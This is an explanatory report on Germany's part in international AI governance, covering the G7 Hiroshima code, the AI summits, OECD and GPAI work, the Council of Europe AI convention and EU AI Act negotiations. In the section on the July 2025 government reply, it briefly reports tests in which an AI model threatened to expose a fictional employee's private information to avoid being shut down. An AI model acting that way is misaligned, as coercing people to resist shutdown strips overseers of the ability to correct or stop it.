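# Germany in international AI governance: the G7, the AI summits, the Council of Europe convention and the national AI safety institute

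## Who sets Germany's position on international AI rules, and what is it?

Germany supports international rules for artificial intelligence in every forum it belongs to. For binding law it relies on the European Union, whose AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies directly in Germany. Elsewhere it has mostly backed political declarations and voluntary commitments by AI companies. Several ministries share responsibility for the German position. The Digital Ministry leads on most AI questions, the Foreign Office speaks for Germany at the United Nations, and other ministries cover AI in their own policy areas. In September 2026 two federal ministers asked for considerably more than voluntary commitments, so older summaries of the German position are out of date.

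The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies whose leaders and ministers issue joint statements. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, writes recommendations and collects data. The AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023, bring governments together with AI developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is the only one of these forums to have produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention.

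### Who speaks for Germany

Under Article 65 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the chancellor sets the general direction of policy and each minister runs a department independently within that direction. AI affects the work of many departments, so many of them have had a say in Germany's position.

Under Olaf Scholz, chancellor from 2021 to 2025, Volker Wissing's combined ministry for digital affairs and transport represented Germany at the G7's digital meetings. The economy ministry had its own commissioner for the digital economy, Anna Christmann, and was also involved in the AI Act. According to Bavaria's state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), the economy and justice ministries presented the planned structure for enforcing the Act to the federal states in September 2024. The Foreign Office dealt with the UN and replied for the federal government when members of parliament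 asked about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation (Bundesregierung, 2024).

Friedrich Merz's government created the Digital Ministry in 2025 under Karsten Wildberger, who has since represented Germany in the G7's digital work. In December 2025, alongside a ministers' meeting in Montréal, he and his Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, issued a statement on closer cooperation, including in the OECD and the G7 (summarised in AI Governance Tracker, *Joint Statement Announcing the Canada-Germany Digital Alliance*, 2025). The Foreign Office, now under Johann Wadephul, remains responsible for the UN, and the labour ministry for the OECD's work on AI and jobs. The Chancellery is involved when the chancellor attends in person, as at G7 summits, and through the National Security Council, which decided in June 2026 to set up AISI Deutschland, the national AI safety institute.

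### What the AI Act leaves to Berlin

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is law in Germany without a German statute. How much it leaves Germany to decide depends on the subject.

The EU AI Act leaves Germany the least room to set its own rules on general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as chatbots. Their providers have had EU duties on transparency and copyright since 2 August 2025. Stricter duties, including risk management, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU AI Office in Brussels supervises the providers directly. Providers of systemic-risk models have to notify the Office, but no general-purpose model needs approval from the Office or a German authority before release.

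The EU sets the rules for AI systems, the products that people and companies use, and member states do most of the enforcement. Germany therefore needs a statute to name and equip its authorities, with the Federal Network Agency at the centre. The EU's AI Act also allows member states to protect workers more strictly than it does. Germany already had a law in this area, which since 2021 has made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert when an employer wants to introduce AI.

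The German government remains in charge of national security, which the EU treaties make the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but if the police take over a system built for the army, the Act applies to it. Military AI is therefore discussed separately, in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and in parliamentary questions such as those that prompted the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026). Germany is also free to study general-purpose AI models itself, since studying a model places no legal duty on its developer, and AISI Deutschland works in this area.

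EU law also limits Germany's power to make international agreements, since only the EU may conclude those that could affect common EU rules. The European Commission therefore represented the EU in the negotiations on the Framework Convention, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) records. G7 statements and summit declarations create no legal duties, and Germany joins them in its own name.

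### The line of July 2025

The German government's fullest statement of its position is *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), a reply to a written question from the opposition party AfD. The Digital Ministry sent the reply on behalf of the whole government, and parliament printed it as Drucksache 21/968 on 22 July 2025.

Asked about international cooperation, the government wrote that it works "in allen internationalen Formaten" (in all international formats) for AI governance that promotes innovation. It wants this governance to keep AI human-centred, safe, trustworthy, sustainable and directed to the common good, and to respect the rights of others, including intellectual property. Other G7 governments would be unlikely to object to any of these aims. The list does not rank them or indicate whether innovation or safety should take priority when the two conflict.

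The government stated that no binding international regulation of AI existed, but also described the Framework Convention as the first AI standard that is binding under international law. These statements seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled because by July 2025 states had signed the treaty and it had not yet entered into force. The government classed everything else as political declarations without legal effect, including the output of the UN, UNESCO, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the summits. It described the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as an attempt to move developers and users towards common standards through voluntary commitments, and did not object to that approach.

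It did say the non-binding texts should be taken seriously because their contents can later become law, citing the OECD's principles and definition of AI as an example.

The AfD had asked about a ban on AI models that change their own code and a moratorium on developing such systems. The government gave these questions one short answer, which described the AI Act and concluded that national rules for AI models "are not planned" alongside it. The AfD had also asked about tests in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, threatened to expose a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The government had no further information on the tests. It said it drew on various sources about what models can do, including the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the first AI summit.

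The reply contains nothing about national security, the one field in which the German government could decide for itself. That omission is weak evidence, because replies to opposition questions tend to be brief and defensive.

Germany's previous coalition had also refused to write national AI rules. "We are not planning any national AI regulation in Germany," Christmann, a Green speaking for that coalition, told the news service Table.Media in an interview while the AI Act was still under negotiation (*AI regulation*, 2023). The 2025 wording is narrower, since it covers only AI models, and it rests on a law already in force. Germany had also argued for lighter rules within the EU. In November 2023 it joined France and Italy in proposing codes of conduct, instead of detailed statutory duties, for the large models on which other products build.

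### What changed in September 2026

Germany's position on international AI rules has changed. In early September 2026 Wildberger called for international oversight of AI modelled on nuclear oversight, according to the news report *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). He was reacting to recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. "Die Risiken sind real" ("The risks are real"), he said. Nuclear oversight is a demanding model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into member states to check their declarations about nuclear material, which it can do because those states have accepted the inspections by treaty.

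Two weeks later, Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, sounded more careful. He told a Berlin radio station not to expect simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026).

On 26 September, Wadephul raised the subject at the UN General Assembly. He criticised AI companies' reliance on voluntary commitments and said that models should be tested better before release and security flaws must be reported, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). US President Donald Trump had rejected tighter regulation shortly before.

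In July 2025, the government described voluntary commitments as the G7's method without further comment. Fourteen months later, its foreign minister treated them as inadequate in a speech to the General Assembly. That speech carries more weight than an interview because a foreign minister speaks there for the state. What Germany would sign is unclear, since neither minister's demand specifies who would test models or what would happen to one that failed. A worldwide authority also looks unlikely with the United States opposed. Both ministers called for action at the international level, so the decision against national rules for AI models is unchanged.

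### From OECD text to binding law

The OECD shows how a text without legal force can end up in law. In 2019 its members adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the OECD AI Principles, the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. Five of the principles concern values:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- respect for human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
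- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Further recommendations to governments cover research, skills and cooperation. Adhering to the Recommendation is a political commitment that no court enforces. Germany adheres to it as an OECD member.

The definition that comes with the principles has probably had more practical effect. Member countries approved its current version in November 2023, as the OECD notes in its explanatory memorandum. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Because the system must infer, the definition covers a program that has learned from past cases which tax returns look suspicious, but not a payroll program that applies a fixed tax formula by following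 steps a person wrote down.

Negotiators in Brussels were settling the AI Act in the same months and adopted this wording almost unchanged. The main difference is that the OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after release, while the AI Act includes both features in the definition itself. The OECD also took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations, and the Framework Convention uses nearly the same definition. The legal paper *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* points out the match with EU law. This helps German companies because a product that counts as AI under one of these texts will almost always count as AI under the others.

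Germany joined the other OECD members in approving the principles and the definition. No distinct German position on the wording of either is on record.

### Germany in GPAI

GPAI began as a French and Canadian initiative to put the OECD principles into practice. Germany was one of the fifteen founding members (fourteen countries and the EU) that issued the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 15 June 2020. The founders set up expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Germany's nominees included Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, and Matthias Spielkamp, co-founder of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch. The Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson joins global initiative as expert on responsible use of AI* reports that both joined the group on responsible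 AI.

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement, according to an OECD (2024) concept note, and the result was a merger, which ministers announced in New Delhi in July 2024. It brought all OECD members and GPAI countries together "on equal footing" (GPAI, 2024), with 44 countries initially (OECD, 2024).

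Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A council of ministers and senior stakeholders gives general direction. A plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme and decide on new members. Admission requires the consent of all existing members, so Germany has a veto. GPAI can advise and run projects but cannot bind its members. Germany hosts none of the partnership's expert centres, which are in Paris, Montréal and Tokyo. No distinct German position on the merger is on record.

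### German money and the OECD's verdict

Germany has had a clearer influence on the OECD's research. The federal government finances the programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), as Kooperation international's *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review zu Deutschland* (2024) notes. The programme measures AI's effects on jobs, skills and labour markets and suggests policies. The labour ministry supports it and still has ties to the OECD, which gave one of the ministry's state secretaries, Michael Schäfer, a place in the opening session of a conference in March 2026. The choice of subject fits the labour ministry's role in Germany's national AI strategy of 2018, which it led together with the research and economy ministries.

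Those three ministries also invited the OECD to review AI in Germany. The OECD published the *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* in June 2024, having interviewed more than 90 people in the second phase alone. The review draws on data from AI-WIPS, which Germany helped to fund. It praises German research and the early national strategy, but finds governance "partly fragmented", with each ministry running its own initiatives and nobody in overall charge. Interviewees worried that Germany had no strategic vision for AI.

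The OECD recommended a coordinating body in the Chancellery. The Digital Ministry, created a year later, is a separate ministry, but it brings together some of the scattered tasks. The chancellor's decree of May 2025 also gave it a right of consent over major IT spending across the federal administration, with some exceptions.

Another recommendation was that Germany make better use of its influence on EU regulation and technical standards. Standards matter because the AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows the resulting standards can presume that it complies with the law on the points they cover. At the time of the review, a German expert from the engineering association VDE chaired the committee drafting the standards.

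## What has Germany agreed to in the G7 and at the AI summits?

Germany has joined the G7's agreements on AI since 2023 and signed the main declaration at all four AI summits. None of these texts creates a legal duty. The most detailed is the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the German government helped negotiate in 2023. That autumn, the government argued, largely without success, that the EU's AI Act should rely on codes of conduct instead of statutory duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models.

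### The Hiroshima AI Process in 2023

In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The group was to hold its discussions by the end of the year. This work became the Hiroshima AI Process.

The digital ministers met by video on 7 September. The G7 (2023) statement contains ten draft principles for developers and a commitment to turn them into a code of conduct. It also allows each jurisdiction to apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or both. The ministers probably would not have agreed without that freedom, because the EU was writing a binding law while the United States relied mainly on promises from its companies.

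On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished principles and code, and called on developers to commit to the code. There were now eleven principles, including a new one under which developers should protect personal data and intellectual property, an issue the ministers had left open in September. The negotiators had also added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information and dropped environmental risks from the one on research.

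Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was in the United States with a delegation when the G7 governments agreed on the code, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). He had gone to Washington and New York to coordinate the next steps on AI with the Americans, and he also discussed common rules for self-driving cars. The timing suggests that he had some part in the final talks, but it does not show how large a part, and six other governments and the EU also had to agree.

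The last step came on 1 December, when the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a "comprehensive policy framework". It combines the principles and the code with an OECD report on generative AI and joint projects, for example against disinformation. The ministers extended the eleven principles, where they fit, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. They added a twelfth, on improving digital skills and sharing information about new risks. They also promised to work on ways to monitor whether companies follow the code.

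### What the code asks of a developer

The code has eleven actions, one for each of the original principles. Three of them give a good idea of the whole:

- Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before they release a system and afterwards. The risks listed in the code include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
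- They should publish what a system can do, where its limits lie, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
- They should give users a way to recognise AI-generated content, such as a watermark, where this is technically feasible.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" that nobody can enforce. A company that released a model without testing it would face no inspection or fine under the code. Many of the code's actions call only for "appropriate" or "robust" measures, and the company decides what those words mean.

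Wissing's ministry said in its announcement, carried in Internationales Verkehrswesen's *G7 nations publish code of conduct for artificial intelligence*, that the code aimed to get companies to commit voluntarily and also offered guidance for planned legislation. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) similarly described the code as an international complement to the binding rules of the AI Act. In October 2023, however, the EU had not yet decided whether the Act would contain binding rules for the models covered by the G7 code.

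### The paper by Germany, France and Italy

The EU's institutions were then negotiating over "foundation models", as general-purpose AI models were usually called. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to place duties on the companies that make them.

Germany wanted the AI Act to require much less of model developers. On 15 November 2023, Anna Christmann of the economy ministry told parliament's digital affairs committee that the government wanted the law to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. She said developers should have to be transparent and provide some general information, while the Act's main duties should apply to applications (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023).

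A few days later the press obtained a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which was based on a Reuters story. Developers would have had to follow a code, but breaking it would have brought no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv (2023). They would also have had to write "model cards", documents that give basic information about a model.

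The three governments mainly argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as TechInformed quotes the paper. A language model that writes birthday greetings can also sort job applications, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. On this view, the law should regulate the sorting of applications, not the model. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments also did not want to put untested rules into a statute.

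Industrial policy was another reason. Two European developers of such models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, had pressed for lighter rules. Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CDU/CSU shared the governing parties' concern about industry. He said in the committee that 73 percent of the large models were in the United States and 15 percent came from China, and he thought it more useful to ask how to get more of them built in Europe.

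In the paper, the three governments sought the same rules of conduct for everyone, including small European companies. According to VOVWORLD, they opposed a proposal to bind only the major providers at first, because customers might then trust the smaller ones less.

Critics replied that a code with no outside checks and no penalties would be little more than a list of good intentions. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an AI Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure.

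The argument about applications also has a weak point, and for the most capable models the critics had the better case. Some faults arise while a developer trains a model and carry over into every product built on it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, so a law that covers only applications puts the duty on the company less able to fulfil it. And if a model can help people make weapons, there may be no commercial application to regulate.

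The negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it places statutory duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. All must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, though many open-source models are exempt. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

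Germany therefore lost on the central point, because the duties are in the law and carry penalties. But the law includes some of what it wanted. The documentation duties resemble the model cards in the joint paper, the heaviest duties apply to only a few models, and a provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies.

### Who reports under the G7 code

The G7 followed up on its promise of monitoring in 2024, under Italy's presidency. It asked the OECD to find ways to track voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a trial, the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions about their practices, covering all eleven actions of the code, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the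 OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The OECD revised the framework in 2026. Version 2.0 is also open to organisations that supply or use advanced AI without developing it. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the revision when they met in Paris under France's presidency. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that France would also start talks on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

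The organisations write the reports about themselves, and the OECD does not check them before publication. It warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The reports still have some value, because journalists and regulators can hold a company to what it has said publicly about its safety testing.

Few German organisations have filed reports. By 30 November 2026 the OECD's list contained 60 reports, three of them from Germany. KYP.ai GmbH filed one in April 2025. An organisation called Data Privacy and AI filed one in the same month and another that appeared in October 2026. Large German technology companies such as SAP and Siemens are not on the list, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported twice.

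Companies probably report when their own government encourages them, and there is little sign that the German government has done so with any success. French organisations went from no reports in 2025 to ten in 2026, the year of France's G7 presidency, and Japan, where the process began, accounts for 17. Companies in Germany may also see little benefit in a voluntary report because they already have to comply with the AI Act, but the Act applies in France too.

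The G7 leaders have agreed only to voluntary texts. At their 2025 summit in Canada, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's first, they issued a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt mainly with bringing AI into public services and small firms. At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders during the June 2026 G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada was in favour, but the lunch had no binding outcome, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

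### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code. The summit was about frontier AI and the most serious risks. Chancellor Olaf Scholz did not go. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) had reported in October that he, the American president and the Canadian prime minister would stay away.

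Wissing represented Germany at the ministers' meeting on the first day, and Benjamin Brake, a senior official in his ministry, replaced him on the second. Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor and economy minister, stood in for Scholz at the leaders' session.

Germany signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. Computer Weekly's list of signatories includes China, and no participating government refused to sign. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks from frontier AI, study them together and develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national rules could differ. The Bletchley summit also set up the scientific panel, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that produces the International AI Safety Report. Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to the panel.

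Two weeks later, officials told parliament's digital committee what Germany had wanted. Brake said that his ministry had worked hard beforehand to get the opportunities of AI onto the agenda. The ministers held a session on them, in which Germany spoke mainly about health. Habeck pressed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. He also raised open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and which he saw as both a benefit and a security risk. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister under Wissing, told the committee that Germany wanted regulation but also to prevent a regulatory race between countries.

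Germany's position on testing is less clear. Naujok, Benkstein and colleagues cited a newspaper report in their written question to the government, *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, that Germany had called for mandatory safety tests and apparently failed to get them. Eight AI companies accepted only voluntary government tests. The question also quotes Wissing's warning at the summit against a "Wettbewerb um die schärfste Regulierung" (a competition for the strictest regulation).

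If the newspaper was right, Germany called for compulsory testing of AI models at the Bletchley Park summit and, within the same month, argued in Brussels against statutory duties for the same models. The government may have preferred a worldwide rule, which would not have put European developers at a disadvantage. But the claim about mandatory tests comes from an opposition party's summary of a press report, and the ministers and officials who briefed the committee did not mention this demand when they described the summit and spoke much more about opportunities.

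### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the leaders meeting by video. Germany, nine other countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The declaration lists safety, innovation and inclusiveness as goals. An accompanying statement of intent covered cooperation between AI safety institutes, although Germany had none.

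On the second day of the Seoul summit, the EU and 27 countries, including Germany, signed a ministerial statement. They planned to work out thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would become severe unless its developer reduced them. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen AI companies, none of them German, made their own safety commitments in Seoul. EU governments, including Germany's, gave the binding AI Act its final approval in Brussels on the first day of the summit, within hours of Germany agreeing to a voluntary declaration in Seoul.

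France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The title no longer included the word "safety", and investment was now prominent. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

Germany signed the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, together with about sixty countries, including China and India. The United States and Britain, Germany's two most important partners in AI safety testing, refused to sign. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

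The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Germany endorsed the final declaration, as did the United States, Britain and China. The declaration is voluntary and deals largely with access to AI, skills and economic growth. The G7's work had a small place in the programme. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* lists an event on the reporting framework that the OECD co-hosted with Japan's communications ministry.

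The summits thus moved from the dangers of frontier AI towards investment and use. Germany could follow without changing its position, because it had already asked for more attention to opportunities in 2023, when Britain wanted to talk about risks. Christmann told the committee at the time that the government's consistent line was to mention both.

The larger German change came in September 2026, in the opposite direction. On 3 September, IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that the G20, a group of large economies that includes Germany, had agreed by consensus on principles meant to speed up innovation and investment. The text Germany accepted was much weaker on safety than the nuclear-style oversight its own minister, Wildberger, had called for early that month.

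### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which would bring the subject back to safety. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate it. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's elements. Britain wants this international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

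English-language coverage from the first days after the announcement mentions no German response. Shortly before the announcement, on 8 October, Merz received Burnham in Berlin, and they agreed to connect young AI companies with industrial customers through an "Industrial Tech Corridor". The *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) contains nothing on AI safety.

The proposal is nevertheless close to the demands on testing and reporting that Wadephul made at the United Nations in September, so Germany would probably not oppose it. It is less clear whether Germany would insist on binding commitments, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member.

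## Has Germany joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, and does it bind Germany?

Germany has not signed the Framework Convention, and the treaty is not yet in force. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, without its member states becoming parties. Although not itself a party, Germany will have to respect the treaty under EU law once it takes effect, because the EU's international agreements bind its member states.

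The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by members of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, and one ratification, by the EU. No EU member state is on the list. The EU does not belong to the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. As long as the EU's members stay out, those three have to come from the 19 Council of Europe countries outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention would enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification.

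### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention places duties on governments. It creates no new human rights, but requires each party to ensure that the use of AI respects existing rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers AI systems from design to retirement and expects stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe.

The treaty's principles are human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. Principles this general would change little by themselves, but the chapters on remedies and risk are more concrete. A person whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about the system and complain to a competent authority. People should also be told when they are dealing with a machine. Governments have to assess the risks of AI systems repeatedly and act on what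 they find. The treaty itself does not ban any use of AI, but it requires governments to consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

Each party also needs an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty but cannot fine a government that ignores it.

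The treaty has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research on unreleased systems only if testing could interfere with people's rights. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law.

### The choice on private companies

Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. Under paragraph 1(a), every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Under paragraph 1(b), parties must also address the risks from other private companies' AI, but they can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare which option it has chosen.

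Norway declared that it would apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. In its declaration, which Overheid.nl reproduces, the EU promises to apply the obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, and other EU laws may contribute. The governments' decision to approve the treaty, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), makes EU law the only means of implementing the treaty within the EU.

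The treaty therefore creates no new duties for companies in Germany. It could matter later, because the EU's international agreements rank above ordinary EU legislation. If the EU cut back the AI Act drastically, the Framework Convention would still set a minimum standard, though a low one because its wording is general.

### How the negotiations narrowed it

A Council of Europe committee began work on the treaty in 2022. The European Commission spoke for all EU countries, including Germany. It was in no hurry, because the AI Act was unfinished and it did not want a treaty that contradicted the Act. The fullest account is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on seven interviews, most of them with people involved in the process. It reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments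 gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations started the following spring.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. The United States, an observer without a vote, wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

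The United States got most of what it wanted in March 2024, but the Commission secured the general duty to address risks from companies and the requirement that each government publicly declare its choice.

The Americans wanted the treaty to cover national security. With China in mind, they argued that rules on security uses would keep out governments that abuse human rights. The Commission refused because EU member states had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and the treaty followed the Act in exempting it.

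Germany's preferences are unclear. The National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, an article from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania as EU countries that seemed to prefer more signatories to a more ambitious text. The article gives no source for this. Hoxtell's study repeats the list and cites the article, so the two accounts are not independent. The study also cites a Euractiv report and an interview with a member of the committee's leadership, but does not indicate which of them, if either, mentioned Germany.

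The claim is still plausible. The AI Act was going to apply in Germany whatever the treaty contained, so a weaker treaty would have done people in Germany little harm, while a stricter one might have driven the Americans away. The claim also fits Germany's resistance to statutory duties for model developers in late 2023. But it is a secondhand report about a group of countries, and no German official has confirmed it on the record.

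### What the critics said

Civil society groups thought the negotiators had conceded too much. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned that rules which did not reliably protect people from companies' AI would be "a blank check for Big Tech". The critics mainly argued that private companies design and operate much of the AI that threatens people's rights, so a treaty aimed mostly at governments misses much of the problem. They also objected to the national security exemption and to the secrecy of the talks. Governments had shut the groups out of the drafting group and given them little time to comment on drafts.

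On 11 March 2024, as the last round of negotiations opened, the EU's data protection supervisor criticised the draft convention's scope, lack of clarity and absence of clear prohibitions, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had concluded in several earlier reports that protecting democracy and human rights from AI would require legal regulation. The final text lets each government decide how much of that regulation applies to companies.

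Defenders of the compromise replied that a treaty with American, Canadian and Japanese support would achieve more than a strict one limited to Europe. Europeans already had the AI Act, so the treaty's added value lay in countries without such a law. The critics won some changes, including a requirement to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The compromise attracted signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but none of them has ratified the convention. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If the United States does not ratify, the EU will have accepted a weaker text mainly to please a country that does not join the convention.

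### Why the EU joined alone

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) concludes, based on the AI Act, that the EU alone should join the Framework Convention. According to the EU's Court of Justice, an agreement can affect common EU rules, and so falls to the EU alone, when EU law already covers its subject "to a large extent". The Commission compared the AI Act with the convention and found that they applied to the same kinds of actors and made the same exemptions.

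National security was the difficult point, because the EU has no power over it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) dealt with this by telling the Commission to take no position on national security at the Conference of the Parties. (The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote, is unrelated to the Council of Europe.)

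The vote on signing the convention ended on 28 August 2024 with 24 delegations in favour and three abstentions, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. Portugal attached a statement arguing that the treaty does not fully exempt national security, since security agencies must still respect human rights law. On that reading, the treaty touches on a subject that belongs to the member states, so the EU does not have sole authority over the treaty.

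Italy took up the argument on 28 July 2025, when all delegations, including Germany's, voted to ask the European Parliament for its consent to ratification. Italy voted in favour but declared that there were grounds for treating the power to join as shared, citing national security and the fact that the AI Act needs national laws to take full effect (Council of the European Union, *Abschluss des schriftlichen Verfahrens*, 2025).

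The second ground is weak, because member states pass national laws to carry out many EU regulations and the underlying rules are still EU rules. The national security argument is better, but it concerns one clause about activities that the treaty otherwise leaves out. The Commission probably has the stronger case, given the Court's test.

Italy was also worried about voting power. If the EU counts as a single party, its 27 countries will share one vote at the Conference, the same as Andorra has alone. The EU therefore wants 27 votes. The Conference has to settle its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any other party could block the EU's request. If the EU doesn't get 27 votes, the governments expect the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU. Italy and France have both insisted on this. The Commission has promised only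 to consider "other appropriate courses of action".

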